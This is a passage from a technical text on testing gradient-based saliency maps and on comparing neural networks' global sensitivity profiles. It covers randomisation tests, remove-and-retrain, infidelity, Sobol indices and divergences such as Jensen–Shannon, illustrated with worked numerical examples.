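where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, and the factor is small. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so random noise gets an almost perfect result. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, and their success may come partly from the noise.

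Binder and colleagues also compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images by replacing the highest-ranked patches with blurred copies and measuring how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient on this test, although it had done worse on the randomisation test.

A partly randomised network may still behave like the original. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its scores remained clearly correlated with the old ones because skip connections carried the signal around that layer. A correct map should change little then. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to see whether maps change at all, not to rank methods by how much their maps change.

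Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a new image classifier and found more similarity when using Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves, than when using rank correlation.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Another approach is to grey out the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. However, a photograph with greyed-out patches is unlike anything in the training data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that this makes it hard to tell whether accuracy falls because the pixels were important or because the image is unfamiliar.

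Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on such images, rather than because information was lost.

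Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and compared the maps with a random ranking and one from an edge filter, neither of which depends on the model.

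On three large sets of photographs, the plain gradient did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal and no better than the edge filter. Integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did about as badly. Averaging the maps of noisy copies of each image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help, but averaging the squared maps or taking their variance, as VarGrad does, did far better than random.

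The result for plain gradients is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the ranking probably used signed values. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients of a single map, without averaging, the map did slightly better than random. Squaring ranks values in the same order as taking their absolute values, so it could change the ranking only if the original used signed values or combined the colour channels differently. A signed ranking puts large negative derivatives last, even though the score is very sensitive to those pixels. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) also argues that absolute values should do better in ROAR, because the test is sensitive to the size of an attribution but not to its sign.

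The gradient probably does only slightly better than random partly because its brightest pixels are scattered. In a ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that the main object was still visible after the gradient's top-ranked pixels were removed. A new network can then use neighbouring pixels to infer much of what is missing. Removing the top-ranked pixels of VarGrad or the squared average, by contrast, tended to erase whole objects.

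VarGrad's success also shows that ROAR doesn't measure sensitivity, since VarGrad's map of any weighted sum is blank.

A deeper weakness is that ROAR never tests the original model on the altered images. Suppose two features are always equal and the original model uses only the first. A correct map ranks the first feature highest, but when ROAR removes it and retrains, the new model uses the second and loses no accuracy, so the correct map looks useless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and remove pixels at several levels partly because accuracy should fall sharply once every copy is gone. This can reveal the redundancy, but not which copy the original model used. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

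A good map can also fail the test because the pattern of grey pixels reveals the class. For example, removing exactly the pixels that show a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses a version of ROAR for tabular data that can't have this problem, because it averages the attributions over the training set and removes the same features from every example. This version therefore tests one global ranking, not the maps of individual inputs.

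### Infidelity and circular tests

Infidelity needs no retraining. Yeh and colleagues define it for a map Φ of a model f at an input x as

infidelity = mean over I of (I·Φ(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here I is a random perturbation that is subtracted from the input, drawn from a distribution the user chooses. The product I·Φ(x) is the fall in output predicted from the map, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall.

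The formula shows why the plain gradient is the best possible map for very small perturbations. Suppose I changes only feature i, by an amount ε. The squared error is then zero exactly when

Φᵢ = [f(x) − f(x − εeᵢ)] / ε

where eᵢ is a list with 1 for feature i and 0 for all the others. As ε shrinks, the right-hand side becomes ∂f/∂xᵢ. The condition for a perfect result has turned into the definition of the derivative, so the test favours the gradient by construction. A low infidelity for tiny perturbations shows little more than that the software computed the derivative correctly.

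Other methods also do well under particular perturbations. Yeh and colleagues proved that setting one feature at a time to zero favours occlusion, which measures the resulting fall in output. Moving the whole input to a baseline favours integrated gradients and any other method that satisfies completeness. The two-unit network at (2, 2) shows both effects. The table shows occlusion and integrated-gradients values divided by the input, so that every map contains rates of change and the methods can be compared. It also includes a blank map, which predicts that the output never changes.

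| Map | One feature lowered by 0.1 | One feature set to 0 | Both features set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, (10, 1) | 0 | 58 | 144 |
| Occlusion, (5, −1) | 0.145 | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, (7, −2) | 0.09 | 10 | 0 |
| Blank, (0, 0) | 0.505 | 52 | 100 |

The first two columns average over the two features. Each method gets a perfect result for its own perturbation. The gradient is the best map for the small change and the worst for the two large ones, where even the blank map has lower infidelity.

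A comparison is circular if it uses the perturbation that defines one of the competing methods. The numbers in the table are all correct, but they don't show that any of the three methods is better in general. For a useful answer, researchers need to choose the perturbation based on what they want to know about the model, before they choose a method.

### Changing the class

If a map is supposed to show why a network chose "terrier" over "poodle", the maps for the two classes should differ. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, computed maps for each image's two most probable classes and measured the overlap between their brightest 5% of pixels. A method passed on a network if its median overlap was significantly below 50%. This is a lenient threshold, since two random selections would share only about 5%.

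They tested Grad-CAM and four related methods on four networks trained on ImageNet. The methods failed in 10 of the 20 combinations. In nine of those, the p-value was about 1, which suggests that the two maps typically shared more than half of their brightest pixels. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet-201, and it failed there too when they took its maps from a different layer.

The study didn't include plain gradients, and their result would depend on whether the output is a score or a probability. In the earlier example with a second class whose score is always 0, the two classes' score gradients at (1, 1) are (6, −3) and (0, 0). Adding 20x₂ to both scores changes these to (6, 17) and (0, 20), so both maps now highlight x₂, although no prediction has changed. With probabilities, a two-class model always has an overlap of 100%, because the two probabilities add up to one, so their gradients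 differ only in sign and the absolute maps are identical. These maps fail the test even though both are correct. A large overlap can also be correct when two similar classes depend on the same parts of the picture.

The researchers' own method, also called CASE, passed on all four networks. It takes the gradient of the target class's score with respect to a layer's feature maps and removes the component shared with the average gradient of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. The second most probable class will often be one of those three, so this test is also partly circular, because it checks for what the method removes.

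Williamson and colleagues also removed the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On this test, CASE performed about as well as the older methods on two networks, better than two of the older methods on a third, and worse than two on the fourth. Maps that differ more between classes therefore don't necessarily identify the pixels that affect the prediction most.

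### Trivial controls in a study of AI-image detectors

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these tests to a practical problem. Online marketplaces approve refunds based on customers' photographs, which image generators have made easy to fake. The researchers trained a detector of generated images and asked whether a map could serve as evidence for its classifications. They compared 15 methods with three trivial controls that don't use the detector: random noise, a bright blob in the centre and the output of an edge filter.

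The established gradient-based methods in this comparison were integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and three versions of Grad-CAM. Plain gradients were not included. A separate run on 184 images measured infidelity for only three of these methods:

| Map | Infidelity |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3.31 |
| Grad-CAM for vision transformers | 2.14 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.22 |
| Constant controls | about 1.1 to 1.2 |

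So maps with no information about the detector predicted its responses better than integrated gradients did. The design of the test may partly explain this. Each perturbation altered a fifth of the image, and the protocol rescaled the maps to fit the output changes. A map with similar positive values everywhere then predicts roughly the same change each time, which is fairly accurate if most perturbations have similar effects.

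For max-sensitivity, Kuturin and colleagues took the largest value of one minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after adding slight noise, which differs from the measure that Yeh and colleagues defined. The three methods scored 0.91 to 1.09, where 1 means that the two rankings are uncorrelated. The constant controls scored 0, as any constant map must.

Some of the same methods did better on a deletion test, which blurred regions in the order each map ranked them and measured the average fall in the detector's score. An early detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map did significantly better than random noise on them. With the final detector, 12 of the 15 methods beat random noise on edited photographs, and 8 did so on fully generated images. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad succeeded on both kinds of image, while all three versions of Grad-CAM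 failed on both. Integrated gradients can do well on deletion and badly on infidelity because deletion uses only the order of the regions, while infidelity also depends on the size of the predicted changes.

The deletion test is partly circular too, because it deletes regions by blurring them, and occlusion makes its map by blurring one patch at a time. When the researchers filled the deleted regions with the average colour instead, their own region-based methods went from scoring worse than random noise to scoring better on the early detector, although neither difference was statistically clear.

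They also tested whether the maps could locate edits, using 200 photographs in which an editing tool had changed a known region. The table shows how often a map's brightest point fell inside that region, the average precision when the map ranks every pixel, and the share of the map's positive values inside the region.

| Map | Brightest point inside | Average precision | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|
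| Edge filter (control) | 65.0% | 0.380 | 25.2% |
| Centre blob (control) | 56.0% | 0.462 | 21.6% |
| Random noise (control) | 7.5% | 0.170 | 16.8% |
| Occlusion | 60.5% | 0.256 | 28.7% |
| Region ensemble | 44.0% | 0.466 | 22.6% |
| SmoothGrad | 30.0% | 0.197 | 22.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 17.0% | 0.180 | 20.7% |

No method that produced usable maps for all the photographs beat the edge filter on the first measure. On the second measure, the best method, the researchers' own region ensemble, only matched the centre blob. The third was the only measure on which some methods beat every control, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were not among them. The centre blob does well mainly because large edits nearly always cover the middle of the picture.

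Locating an edit is also a different task from explaining the detector. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, calls a map's agreement with a known location "plausibility" and assesses it separately from fidelity to the model. The detector flagged only 75 of the 200 edited photographs. It may have barely responded to the edit in the other 125, and if so, a correct map would have been dark at the edited location.

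### Which tests can refute a map and which can support one

Weight randomisation can rule out a map, but passing the test is only weak evidence that a map reflects the model. If the model's responses change completely and the map doesn't, the map doesn't describe those responses. A map passes if it changes, but random noise would pass too. The plain gradient is almost guaranteed to pass because it measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, which is what randomising the weights alters.

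Changing the class can refute the narrower claim that a map alone explains why the model scored one class above another. The claim fails if both classes have the same map, though that map may still describe the model's sensitivity correctly. ROAR and location tests can support the claim that a method finds informative pixels or objects. Neither can settle whether a map accurately reflects a particular model, because ROAR trains new models and location tests use a target the model may not have used.

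Infidelity and deletion without retraining compare the map with the model's responses, so they can provide evidence for or against the map. But their results apply only to the perturbations used, and large perturbations can produce images unlike the training data. Both tests need trivial controls. A blank map is a particularly useful control for infidelity, because a map that scores worse than a blank one is less accurate than predicting no change in the model's output.

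For a plain gradient, the most useful result is therefore how large a perturbation can get before the gradient predicts the change in score no better than the blank map. In the two-unit network, when both features fall equally from (2, 2), the gradient's prediction is exact for falls of up to 0.5 and better than the blank map's for falls of up to 1.6.

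## Averaging gradients over a dataset into a global profile

A sensitivity map describes a model at one input, so comparing two whole models requires a summary of their gradients over many inputs. A global sensitivity profile is one such summary, with one number per feature, averaged over a dataset.

### Three averages and cancellation

Let gᵢ be the derivative of the chosen output with respect to feature i at one example. Researchers average it over the dataset in three main ways:

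- the signed profile is the mean of gᵢ
- the absolute profile is the mean of |gᵢ|
- the squared profile is the mean of gᵢ²

Dividing an absolute or squared profile by its sum gives a normalised profile, whose values are positive or zero and add up to one. This doesn't work for a signed profile, which can have negative values or a sum of zero.

The function f = x₁ + x₂² has gradient (1, 2x₂). If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), each has an average absolute value of about 0.80.

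| Profile | x₁ | x₂ | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1 | 0 | not defined |
| Absolute | 1 | 1.60 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| Squared | 1 | 4 | 0.20, 0.80 |

The signed profile makes x₂ look irrelevant, although x₂ is the more influential feature by both other measures. The slope in x₂ has the same sign as x₂, so positive and negative slopes cancel in the average.

Kjems and colleagues (2002) squared the derivatives to avoid cancellation. Their maps, like those of Mørch and colleagues (1995), each summarised a classifier of brain scans in a single picture. Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, also square the derivatives, but take the square root of each average before scaling the results to add up to 100. In the example, this gives 33 and 67 instead of 20 and 80. Taking the root keeps the features in the same order but makes the profile more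 even, so two studies can report quite different percentages for the same gradients.

Cancellation is sometimes useful. The rippled function from earlier sections is almost a straight line with a slope of 1. Over a dataset that covers many ripples, its signed profile is about 1, but its squared profile is about 5,000. A large squared value can come from either a strong effect that changes direction or tiny fluctuations that hardly affect the output.

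Reporting both the mean and the standard deviation of the derivatives helps, as Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) do in *NeuralSens*, a software package for analysing neural networks. The squared profile equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. For x₂ in the example, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, so its squared profile of 4 comes entirely from variation in the slope. For x₁, the standard deviation is 0, so its effect is a straight line.

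### Keeping the signs by clustering

Squaring the gradients stops them from cancelling but also removes the direction of each effect. In *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues (2012) looked for a way to keep the direction. Six people lay in a brain scanner while a flickering checkerboard appeared on the left half of a screen, the right half, both halves or neither. One classifier had to separate "left or right" from "both or neither".

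This grouping makes signed gradients cancel when they are averaged. Each half of the screen activates the visual cortex on the opposite side of the brain, so more activity in the left visual cortex makes a "left" scan look like "both", but makes a "right" scan look even more like "right". The derivative for the same voxel therefore has opposite signs in "left" and "right" scans, even though they belong to the same class.

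To test how reproducible the maps were, Rasmussen and colleagues correlated maps from classifiers trained on different halves of the group. The correlation averaged 0.36 for signed maps of a class, compared with 0.76 and 0.78 for the squared maps of the two classes.

They solved this by averaging only over scans with similar gradients. To group the scans, they joined each one and its gradient into a single vector, reduced these vectors to two dimensions and fitted a Gaussian mixture. They used cross-validation to choose the number of clusters, which was two for each class. They then computed one signed map per cluster, weighting each scan by its probability of belonging to that cluster.

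The clusters recovered the original conditions, which the class labels had hidden. In one of them, "right" scans had an average weight of 0.986 and "left" scans 0.004. The correlations rose to between 0.53 and 0.61. They are still lower than for squared maps, but signed maps are harder to match because they must agree in direction as well as size. The experiment was also an easy case for clustering, because Rasmussen and colleagues had built each class from exactly two conditions. A class of ordinary photographs might need too many clusters to give a useful summary.

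### Squared profiles and shares of variance

Engineers use the same average of squared gradients to find which uncertain inputs to a slow computer simulation they can safely ignore. In their field, global sensitivity analysis, it is called a derivative-based global sensitivity measure. They usually compare it with the total Sobol index, which measures how much of the output's variance involves a given input.

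*Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2016) explains the connection. If the inputs are independent, a function with finite variance can be written in exactly one way as a sum of a constant, terms that depend on one input, terms that depend on two, and so on, where each term averages to zero over any of its inputs. The variances of these terms add up to the variance of the output. The total Sobol index of xᵢ is the share of this variance that comes from all terms containing xᵢ.

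In the example, x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂² has a variance of 2, so the total Sobol indices are 1/3 and 2/3. They match the normalised square roots above only by coincidence. For x₁ + 2x₂², the normalised square roots are 0.20 and 0.80, while the total Sobol indices are 0.11 and 0.89.

The squared profile sets an upper limit on the total index:

Sobol indexᵢ ≤ Cᵢ × (mean of gᵢ²) / (variance of f)

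Cᵢ is the Poincaré constant, which depends only on the distribution of xᵢ. For a normal distribution it is the variance, so it is 1 here. The proof uses the Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of one variable by C times its mean squared slope. We apply it to the sum of all the terms containing xᵢ, with the other inputs fixed. This sum has the same derivative with respect to xᵢ as f, because the remaining terms don't contain xᵢ. Averaging over the other inputs then gives the result.

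The limits in the example are 1/3 and 4/3. The first equals the true index because the Poincaré inequality holds with equality for a linear function of a normal input. The second is useless because no share can exceed 1.

A low limit therefore proves that an input has little influence, but an input with a high limit may or may not have much. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) reports both cases in a test function with 20 inputs. Ten inputs had almost no influence, and their limits were all 0.014 or less. Another input had a limit of 7.98 but a true index of only 0.165. The derivatives took 210,000 evaluations of the function, compared with 4.4 million for the Sobol indices. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (Heredia, 2026) notes that researchers typically use derivative-based measures to screen out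 unimportant inputs and rarely use them alone to quantify influence.

Horel and colleagues screened a neural network's inputs in a similar way, but without the inequality. Their network predicted credit-card defaults from 23 features, and about ten of these accounted for 90% of the profile. A smaller network trained on those ten had a test error of 18.5%, compared with 18.7% for the original. As with ROAR, retraining doesn't show that the original network ignored the other features.

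### Correlated inputs

The inequality assumes independent inputs, but inputs in real data are rarely independent. If inputs are correlated, the terms of the decomposition can be correlated too, and their variances no longer add up to the output variance. Hart (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, warns that methods designed for independent inputs then give results that are hard to interpret.

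Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs are standard normal and have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of f is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. x₁ alone accounts for 95% of this variance because it also reveals most of x₂. If we already know x₂, learning x₁ accounts for only the remaining 5%. Both are reasonable measures of how much x₁ matters, and the same two figures apply to x₂. The formula for the upper limit gives 1/3.8, or 26%, so it no longer limits the first figure.

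*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) covers one alternative, which averages the variance that an input adds over every order in which we could learn the inputs. Here it gives each input 50%. Another is to compute a single index for each block of correlated inputs, but this doesn't give the contribution of each input, an objection raised in *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013). Heredia extends the inequality to blocks that are independent of one another and, in a flood model with three pairs of dependent inputs, gets tighter limits than earlier work. But almost all the pixels in a photograph depend on each other, so the whole picture would be a single block.

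The squared profile is still well defined when the inputs are correlated. It is (1, 1) for x₁ + x₂ whatever the correlation, and it correctly describes how the function responds when one input changes and the other stays fixed. Correlation only prevents us from interpreting the profile as shares of variance.

### Combinations of features

A profile treats each feature separately, so it can't show whether features work together or against each other. For example, (x₁ + x₂)² depends on the sum of the features and (x₁ − x₂)² on their difference, but both functions have the same three profiles if the inputs are independent and standard normal. The signed profile is (0, 0) and the squared profile is (8, 8) for both.

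Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014), in *Principal Sensitivity Analysis*, solve this by averaging the products of derivatives as well as their squares. The results form a matrix K:

Kᵢⱼ = mean of gᵢ × gⱼ

The squared profile lies on the diagonal of K. The two off-diagonal entries are 8 for the sum and −8 for the difference.

K also gives the model's sensitivity to any combination of input changes. For a unit vector v in the input space, the mean squared slope along v is vᵀKv. This is largest along the eigenvector of K with the largest eigenvalue, which Koyamada and colleagues call the principal sensitivity map. The map is (0.71, 0.71) for the sum and (0.71, −0.71) for the difference. In both cases its eigenvalue is 16, and the perpendicular direction has eigenvalue 0. An eigenvector remains valid if all its signs are reversed, so only the relative signs carry information. Further eigenvectors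 give the second map, the third and so on, as in principal component analysis, except that this method doesn't subtract the mean gradient first.

In the first experiment, a network learned to recognise the digits 0 to 9 from noisy copies of ten fixed templates, with an error of 0.36%. Koyamada and colleagues computed maps for the log-probability of each digit. The squared profiles showed which strokes mattered, but not whether a digit must have or must not have them. The principal maps gave these two kinds of stroke opposite signs, so complete figures of 2, 4, 5 and 9 were visible in the maps for those digits.

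The later maps were useful too. On pictures of nines and fours, the log-probability of "9" was more sensitive to the third map than to the first. The third map was strongest on the top stroke, the only difference between the two templates. About ten of the 784 possible directions accounted for most of the sensitivity in such comparisons.

### Which class to differentiate

A classifier has one output per class, so a profile also depends on how the researcher combines them. Kjems and colleagues used log-probabilities, and for each class they averaged only over examples of that class. Rasmussen and colleagues instead averaged the squared derivatives of every class's log-probability over all the scans. They also made maps for pairs of classes, such as one showing how "right" scans would have to change to be classified as "left".

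A third option uses all the classes but weights each by its predicted probability. Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, published in June, do this for one image at a time. Their matrix has the same form as K, but averages over the classes instead of over a dataset:

F(x) = Σ_c p_c × (∇ log p_c)(∇ log p_c)ᵀ

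For a small change δ in the image, ½δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities before and after the change. Averaging the diagonal of F over a dataset would give a squared profile that requires no choice of class.

The three options can give very different profiles. With two classes, each is a weighted average of the squared derivatives of the score difference. The weight of an example depends on the probability that the model gives its correct class:

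| Log-probabilities used | Weight at 50% | Weight at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| All classes equally | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| The example's own class | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| All classes, weighted by probability | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

The first option gives a confident prediction about twice the weight of an uncertain one. The second, Kjems and colleagues' version, gives it 1/2,500 of the weight, so the resulting profile mostly describes the model near the boundary between classes, even if nearly all the data lie far from it.

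Sengupta and Anastasio tested their matrix on chest X-rays, scans of the retina and brain scans with an artificial signal. They used the matrix's main eigenvectors to split each image into a sensitive part and a remainder, then replaced 1% to 3% of the pixels with noise. Their method separated harmful from harmless replacements better than six other methods, including Grad-CAM.

The comparison left out the plain gradient, which matters because the X-rays had only two classes, normal and enlarged heart. With two classes, F has only one direction with a nonzero eigenvalue, the gradient of the score difference, so the sensitive part is an ordinary sensitivity map multiplied by a constant. The supposedly harmless pixels were also chosen inconsistently. For the other methods, they were the lowest-ranked pixels in the same map, but for the new method they were the pixels with the smallest values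 in the remainder. Since the remainder is nearly the whole image, these were probably mostly dark pixels.

### Steep slopes that an average hides

Two features can have the same average sensitivity if the output responds moderately to one everywhere and strongly to the other in a small region. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, tell these cases apart with α-curves, which plot a family of averages:

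M_α = (mean of |gᵢ|^α)^(1/α)

At α = 1, M_α is the absolute profile, and at α = 2 it is the square root of the squared profile. As α grows, the steepest slopes count for more, and M_α approaches the largest absolute derivative in the dataset. The curve is flat if the size of the slope is the same everywhere. In x₁ + x₂², the curve for x₁ stays at 1, while that for x₂ rises from 1.60 at α = 1 to 2 at α = 2 and 2.63 at α = 4.

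The order of the features can change as α increases. In a network that predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings of 42 people, the patient's sex ranked first at α = 1, but by α = 4 two measures of irregular pitch ranked above it. In a model of Californian house prices, longitude had a higher average sensitivity than latitude, but latitude had the steepest slope anywhere in the data.

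The main demonstration is less convincing. It uses 50,000 examples of

y = x₁² + 2x₂ + 0.1 × ∛x₃

with standard normal inputs. The averages rank x₃ far below the other two, but its curve rises above theirs at high α, which Pizarroso and colleagues take as evidence of a local importance that other methods miss. The slope of a cube root is indeed unlimited near zero. But when x₃ moves from −0.001 to 0.001, y changes by only 0.02, and the whole term accounts for about 0.1% of the variance of y.

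The height of the curve also depends on chance. For any α of 1.5 or more, the true average for x₃ is infinite, so the value in a dataset depends on how close the nearest example is to zero. It also tends to grow with the size of the dataset. A rising curve is therefore a good reason to look at the examples with the steepest slopes, but it is not enough to show that a feature matters there.

### The dataset and the scale of the features

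A profile describes a model on a particular dataset. If the mean of x₂ in the first example moves from 0 to 1, the function x₁ + x₂² stays the same, but its squared profile changes from (1, 4) to (1, 8) and its signed profile from (1, 0) to (1, 2). Horel and colleagues average over the training data to describe what a network has learned, while Koyamada and colleagues use test data. Either choice can be sensible, but a comparison of two models must use the same inputs for both.

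The scale of the features matters even more than it does for a single map, because squaring exaggerates it. Switching a distance from metres to kilometres multiplies its squared profile by a million. Lamboni and colleagues show the effect in a model of river flooding:

| Input | Total Sobol index | Mean squared derivative | Upper limit on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow rate (m³/s) | 0.353 | 0.0000013 | 2.807 |
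| Dyke height (m) | 0.276 | 0.84 | 0.340 |
| Downstream level (m) | 0.186 | 1.12 | 0.561 |
| Bank level (m) | 0.036 | 0.84 | 0.105 |

With raw derivatives, the bank level scores about 650,000 times higher than the flow rate, even though the flow rate has the greatest influence. This happens because the flow rate varies by thousands of units and the bank level by at most one, so a one-unit change is small for the flow rate but covers the bank level's whole range. Multiplying each score by the Poincaré constant of the input's distribution corrects most of the error. For normally distributed inputs, dividing each feature by its standard deviation has the same effect, because the Poincaré constant of a normal distribution is its variance.

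Even with standardised inputs, a nonlinear change of scale can alter the profile. Roustant and colleagues consider x₁ + x₂ with independent standard normal inputs, where the squared profile is (1, 1). If we replace each input with its percentile, the Sobol indices stay the same, but both mean squared derivatives become infinite, because near the extremes a small change in percentile corresponds to a very large change in the original value.

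Gradients can also mislead for features with only two values, such as sex in the Parkinson's data. For example, the function max(0, x − 0.5) has a slope of 0 at x = 0 but rises by 0.5 when x changes to 1. Horel and colleagues argue that derivatives suit such features because a network treats them as continuous, but switching the value and measuring the change in output is safer.

### When a pixel means something different in every image

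Averaging gradients makes sense only if a feature stands for the same thing in every example. A column of a table usually does. A voxel in a brain scan does after registration, which shifts and warps each scan to fit a standard brain. Rasmussen and colleagues registered their scans before training their classifiers. But a pixel in an ordinary photograph may show a dog's ear in one picture and grass in the next.

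Suppose a model looks for an object that appears at pixel A in half the images and at pixel B in the other half. Its gradients are (4, 0) for the first half and (0, 4) for the second, so its absolute profile is (2, 2). Another model with a gradient of (2, 2) for every image has the same absolute profile, although it depends on both pixels in every image. Their squared profiles are (8, 8) and (4, 4), but these become identical after normalisation.

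Koyamada and colleagues encountered this problem when they repeated their experiment on MNIST, whose handwritten digits vary in position and slant. The network was still accurate, with an error of 1.37%, but the squared profiles and principal maps were much harder to interpret than those for the fixed templates. The clearest finding was that the outer edges of the image hardly mattered. Registration is difficult here because each digit would need its own template, and choosing the template requires knowing the digit first.

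For unaligned photographs, a profile over pixels probably shows little more than where objects tend to appear. A researcher could instead add up the squared derivatives within units that keep their meaning from image to image, such as labelled parts of an object, and then average over images. Larger parts would get higher values just because they contain more pixels, so the researcher would also have to decide whether to divide by area.

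## Comparing two models' profiles with a divergence

Two models that respond to the same features should have similar global sensitivity profiles. Profile agreement measures this similarity by normalising both profiles and comparing them with a divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. The measure has no standard version, and small choices in how it is computed can change the result a lot.

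### Five steps from two models to one number

1. Compute the gradients of both models at the same inputs.
2. Differentiate the same output in both models.
3. Average both sets of gradients by the same rule, such as the mean of the squares.
4. Divide each profile by its sum.
5. Compare the two normalised profiles with a divergence.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), defined in the next part, is convenient for step 5. It ranges from 0 for equal profiles to ln 2 (about 0.69) for profiles with no feature in common, so we can use it to see how much the earlier steps matter.

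In the previous section's example, x₁ + x₂², moving the mean of x₂ from 0 to 1 changes the normalised squared profile from (0.20, 0.80) to (0.11, 0.89). The JS divergence between these two profiles is 0.008, even though both come from the same function.

A mismatch in the output can distort the comparison more. In the earlier example illustrating Srinivas and Fleuret's point about class scores, adding 20x₂ to both scores changed the first score's gradient from (6, −3) to (6, 17) but left every prediction the same. The normalised squares change from (0.80, 0.20) to (0.11, 0.89), giving a JS of 0.26. With log-probabilities, the JS is 0, as it should be when the predictions are identical.

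We also need to differentiate the output for the same class in both models at each input, such as the class that the original model predicts. If we instead use each model's own predicted class, we compare gradients of different outputs wherever the models disagree.

The averaging rule changes the scale of the result. Suppose two models have the squared profiles (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Their JS is 0.0064, or 0.0015 if we take square roots before normalising, as Horel and colleagues do. JS values from studies that use different rules therefore aren't comparable.

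### Kullback–Leibler, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger

Let P and Q be the normalised profiles of the two models, and let Pᵢ and Qᵢ be the shares of feature i. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average logarithm of the ratio between the shares, with P as the weights:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ × ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

For P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), this is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) = 0.1116 − 0.0863 + 0 = 0.0253

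JS compares each profile with their average, M = (P + Q)/2, and takes the mean of the two results:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is (0.45, 0.35, 0.2). The two KL values are 0.00643 and 0.00630, so JS is about 0.0064.

The Hellinger distance uses the square roots of the shares:

H(P, Q) = √( Σᵢ (√Pᵢ − √Qᵢ)² )

The table adds three other measures, which later parts explain.

| Measure | Value for P and Q | Possible values |
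|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.0253 | 0 to infinity |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.0258 | 0 to infinity |
| JS | 0.0064 | 0 to 0.69 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.113 | 0 to 1.41 |
| Wasserstein distance, all features 1 apart | 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.973 | 0 to 1 |
| Rank correlation | 0.87 | −1 to 1 |

A named measure can have several versions. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, note that some texts rescale the Hellinger distance to a maximum of 1 and others use its square. For P and Q, the original, rescaled and squared versions are 0.113, 0.080 and 0.013. With base-2 logarithms, JS has a maximum of 1, and its value for P and Q is 0.0092.

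The Hellinger distance, the Wasserstein distance and the square root of JS also satisfy the triangle inequality, unlike KL. This helps when comparing more than two models. If a compressed model is within 0.1 of the original and a surrogate is within 0.1 of the compressed model, the surrogate is within 0.2 of the original.

### Direction and zeros

KL depends on the order of the profiles. The two orders give nearly the same value for P and Q, but the difference can be infinite if one model doesn't use a feature. For a surrogate with the profile R = (0.6, 0.4, 0), KL(P‖R) is infinite because its last term is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0). KL(R‖P) is 0.22, because the zero share in R adds nothing to the sum. Such zeros are common, since many surrogates are simple formulas that use only a few of the original model's inputs.

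KL(original‖surrogate) therefore heavily penalizes a surrogate for dropping a feature that the original uses, while KL(surrogate‖original) heavily penalizes it for picking up a feature that the original ignores. Papers need to write out the formula because the notation varies. Gibbs and Su weight by the first profile in the brackets, but *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) weights by the second.

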